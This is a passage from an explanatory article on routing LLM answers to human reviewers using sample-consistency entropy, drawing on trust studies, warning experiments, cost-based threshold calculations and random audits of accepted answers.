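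Showing people more samples can also falsely reassure them. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers to it, one set with similar passages highlighted. They found no statistically significant effect on trust, which isn't surprising with so few participants. In interviews, some people said that similar answers made the model seem reliable, and one took the variety as a sign of the model's knowledge.

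One of their questions was a logic puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Eight of the ten answers the researchers reproduce begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family. The disagreement was a good reason to flag the question, but a reviewer who went with the majority would choose the wrong answer.

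An interface can help reviewers look at the evidence instead of counting how many samples agree. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) presents one that shows how consistently other samples support each claim in an answer, and lets the user open the passages that support or contradict it. For a medical or legal question, it would make sense to add a link to an outside source, since the samples only show what the model tends to say.

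Training may also affect how much people rely on inconsistent answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied less on inconsistent answers than on consistent ones, and the drop was larger among people who had first watched a video that presented language models as machines.

### Do warnings improve people's decisions?

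A warning is useful only if people respond by rejecting wrong answers more often than right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025) with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered each question on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong.

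The study compared ordinary advice with three alternatives. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted the words to which GPT-4o had given low probabilities, and the third left out the final answer so that people had to infer it from the reasoning. The table shows the results for logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
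|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder statistically significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to reject more right advice, but that change wasn't statistically significant. None of the alternatives significantly improved the accuracy of the final answers.

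These figures suggest that warnings are more useful when the advice is less likely to be right. If 80% of the advice were right, highlighting would lower the share of good decisions from 62% to 54%, because people would reject too much good advice. If only 30% were right, as with the GPT-4o answers that the radiology filter flagged at 0.3, highlighting would raise the share from 51% to 59%. This calculation assumes that people would respond the same way in a different task, but it supports showing warnings only on flagged answers.

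### Do answers without a flag get less scrutiny?

None of these experiments tested whether labelling an answer as having passed a consistency check changes how carefully people review it. Wienholt and colleagues say selective answering might lead clinicians to rely too much on the accepted answers, and that researchers need to study this with real users.

One experiment found that showing people a model's uncertainty can make them check its answers less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for each step in the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words. The scores came from the model's own estimates and its token probabilities, not from repeated samples.

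People who saw scores for each step opened a link on 31.8% of the questions, while those who saw only the answer did so on 55.7%. They also searched the web less often (24.7% compared with 34.2%). Shading on words made people agree with the model more often. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups and did not differ significantly. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the step scores to judge the answer instead of looking for outside evidence.

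Ordinary users may already do little checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. A "passed" label can't make those people check much less.

The risk is greater for experts who already check every answer. Suppose reviewers correct every flagged error and users stop checking everything else. The radiology filter at 0.3 would then remove about 50% of GPT-4.1's errors. That would be an improvement for users who had noticed 30% of the errors themselves, but radiologists who had noticed 70% would be left with more errors than before. A team should avoid describing unflagged answers as verified unless it knows that its users rarely check answers.

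### How should a team set the threshold?

A team can set the entropy threshold according to how many answers it has time to review. The software sorts answers by entropy, and reviewers start with the highest and continue until they run out of time. In the radiology study, a team with time for 207 of the 706 answers would need a threshold of 0.6 for GPT-4o and would find 171 errors. For GPT-4.1, it would need a threshold of 0.3 and would find 161 errors.

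This makes the workload predictable, but it doesn't show whether the team has enough reviewers. For that, the team has to compare the cost of a review with the cost of a missed error. Reviewing an answer is worthwhile if:

p × f × m > r

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, f is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, m is the cost of an error that reaches a user, and r is the cost of the review. To estimate p, the team needs graded answers from its own model. The next table gives estimates of p for three ranges of entropy in the radiology study.

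| Entropy (base 10) | GPT-4o answers | Share wrong | GPT-4.1 answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 207 | 83% | 80 | 89% |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.6 | 165 | 55% | 127 | 71% |
| 0.3 or below | 334 | 24% | 499 | 32% |

Suppose a review costs $2 and the reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong answers. If a missed error costs $5, a review is worthwhile when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being wrong. The team should then review every answer above 0.3 for both models. If a missed error costs $4, the cut-off rises to 62.5%, and the middle range is still worth reviewing for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-4o.

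If a missed error costs $20, the cut-off falls to 12.5%. Even the lowest range has a much higher error rate than that, so the team should read every answer unless it finds that the unanimous ones are far more accurate than the rest of that range. A mistaken diagnosis could cost far more than $20, and then neither of the study's thresholds would make it safe to skip review.

Some missed errors also do more harm than others. A drug dose with a 10% chance of being wrong may deserve review before a trivia answer with an 80% chance. If the wrong dose would cost $1,000 and the wrong trivia answer $5, the expected losses are $100 and $4. The team should therefore sort its queue by expected loss if it can even roughly estimate the cost of each type of error.

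The check was unusually expensive in this study. Wienholt and colleagues estimate that it cost $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, including $0.61 to test whether the samples meant the same thing. For 706 questions, that is about $508. At the 0.3 threshold, reviewers would read 372 answers to find 262 errors, compared with about 542 if they picked answers at random. The filter therefore saves about 170 reviews, so it saves money only if each review costs more than about $3.

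The researchers compared every pair of samples in both directions, which takes 210 calls for 15 samples. Many of these calls are avoidable. Comparing each sample with one representative per cluster, as Farquhar and colleagues did, would take 28 calls when all the samples agree. The researchers estimate a delay of only about six seconds if all the calls at each stage run in parallel.

Teams should track the false-positive rate whichever method they use, because the best method can depend on how many false alarms they can accept, as the BNY tests showed. The rate can also differ between models. At a threshold of 0.3, the radiology filter flagged 30% of GPT-4o's correct answers but only 12% of GPT-4.1's.

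### Why check answers that weren't flagged?

A team that reads only flagged answers can't tell how many errors it is missing. At the 0.3 threshold, the filter missed twice as many errors from GPT-4.1 as from GPT-4o. Reviewers might still think it worked better on GPT-4.1, because 78% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. To measure the missed errors, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted answers.

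Suppose a service accepts 5,000 answers a week without review. Reviewers check a random 200 and find ten errors. The estimated error rate is 5%, or 250 errors a week, with a plausible range of roughly 140 to 450. If they found no errors in the 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 75 errors a week. At $2 per review, the audit would cost $400 a week.

The sample should include enough answers of each important type to measure that type's error rate. A random 100 of GPT-4.1's 499 accepted radiology answers would contain about six on abnormalities, and five or six of those would be wrong. That is enough to raise suspicion but too few to measure the error rate well. If the team deliberately checks more answers of one type, it needs to calculate each type's error rate separately and weight it by how common that type is. Otherwise, the overall estimate will be too high or too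 low.

It would also help to mix the audited answers into the normal queue without marking them. Reviewers who know that an answer passed the check may read it less carefully, and those who know that most answers in the queue are wrong may reject too many right ones. With a mixed queue, the team can compare reviewers' decisions on both groups under the same conditions.

The audit can also uncover repeated errors, which never reach the queue on their own. Once reviewers find some, the team can look for patterns and send similar questions to a person, whatever their score. It can also use the graded answers to test a second model as a verifier. The team should repeat the audit when it changes its model, since the radiology results show that the same threshold can miss twice as many errors after an upgrade.
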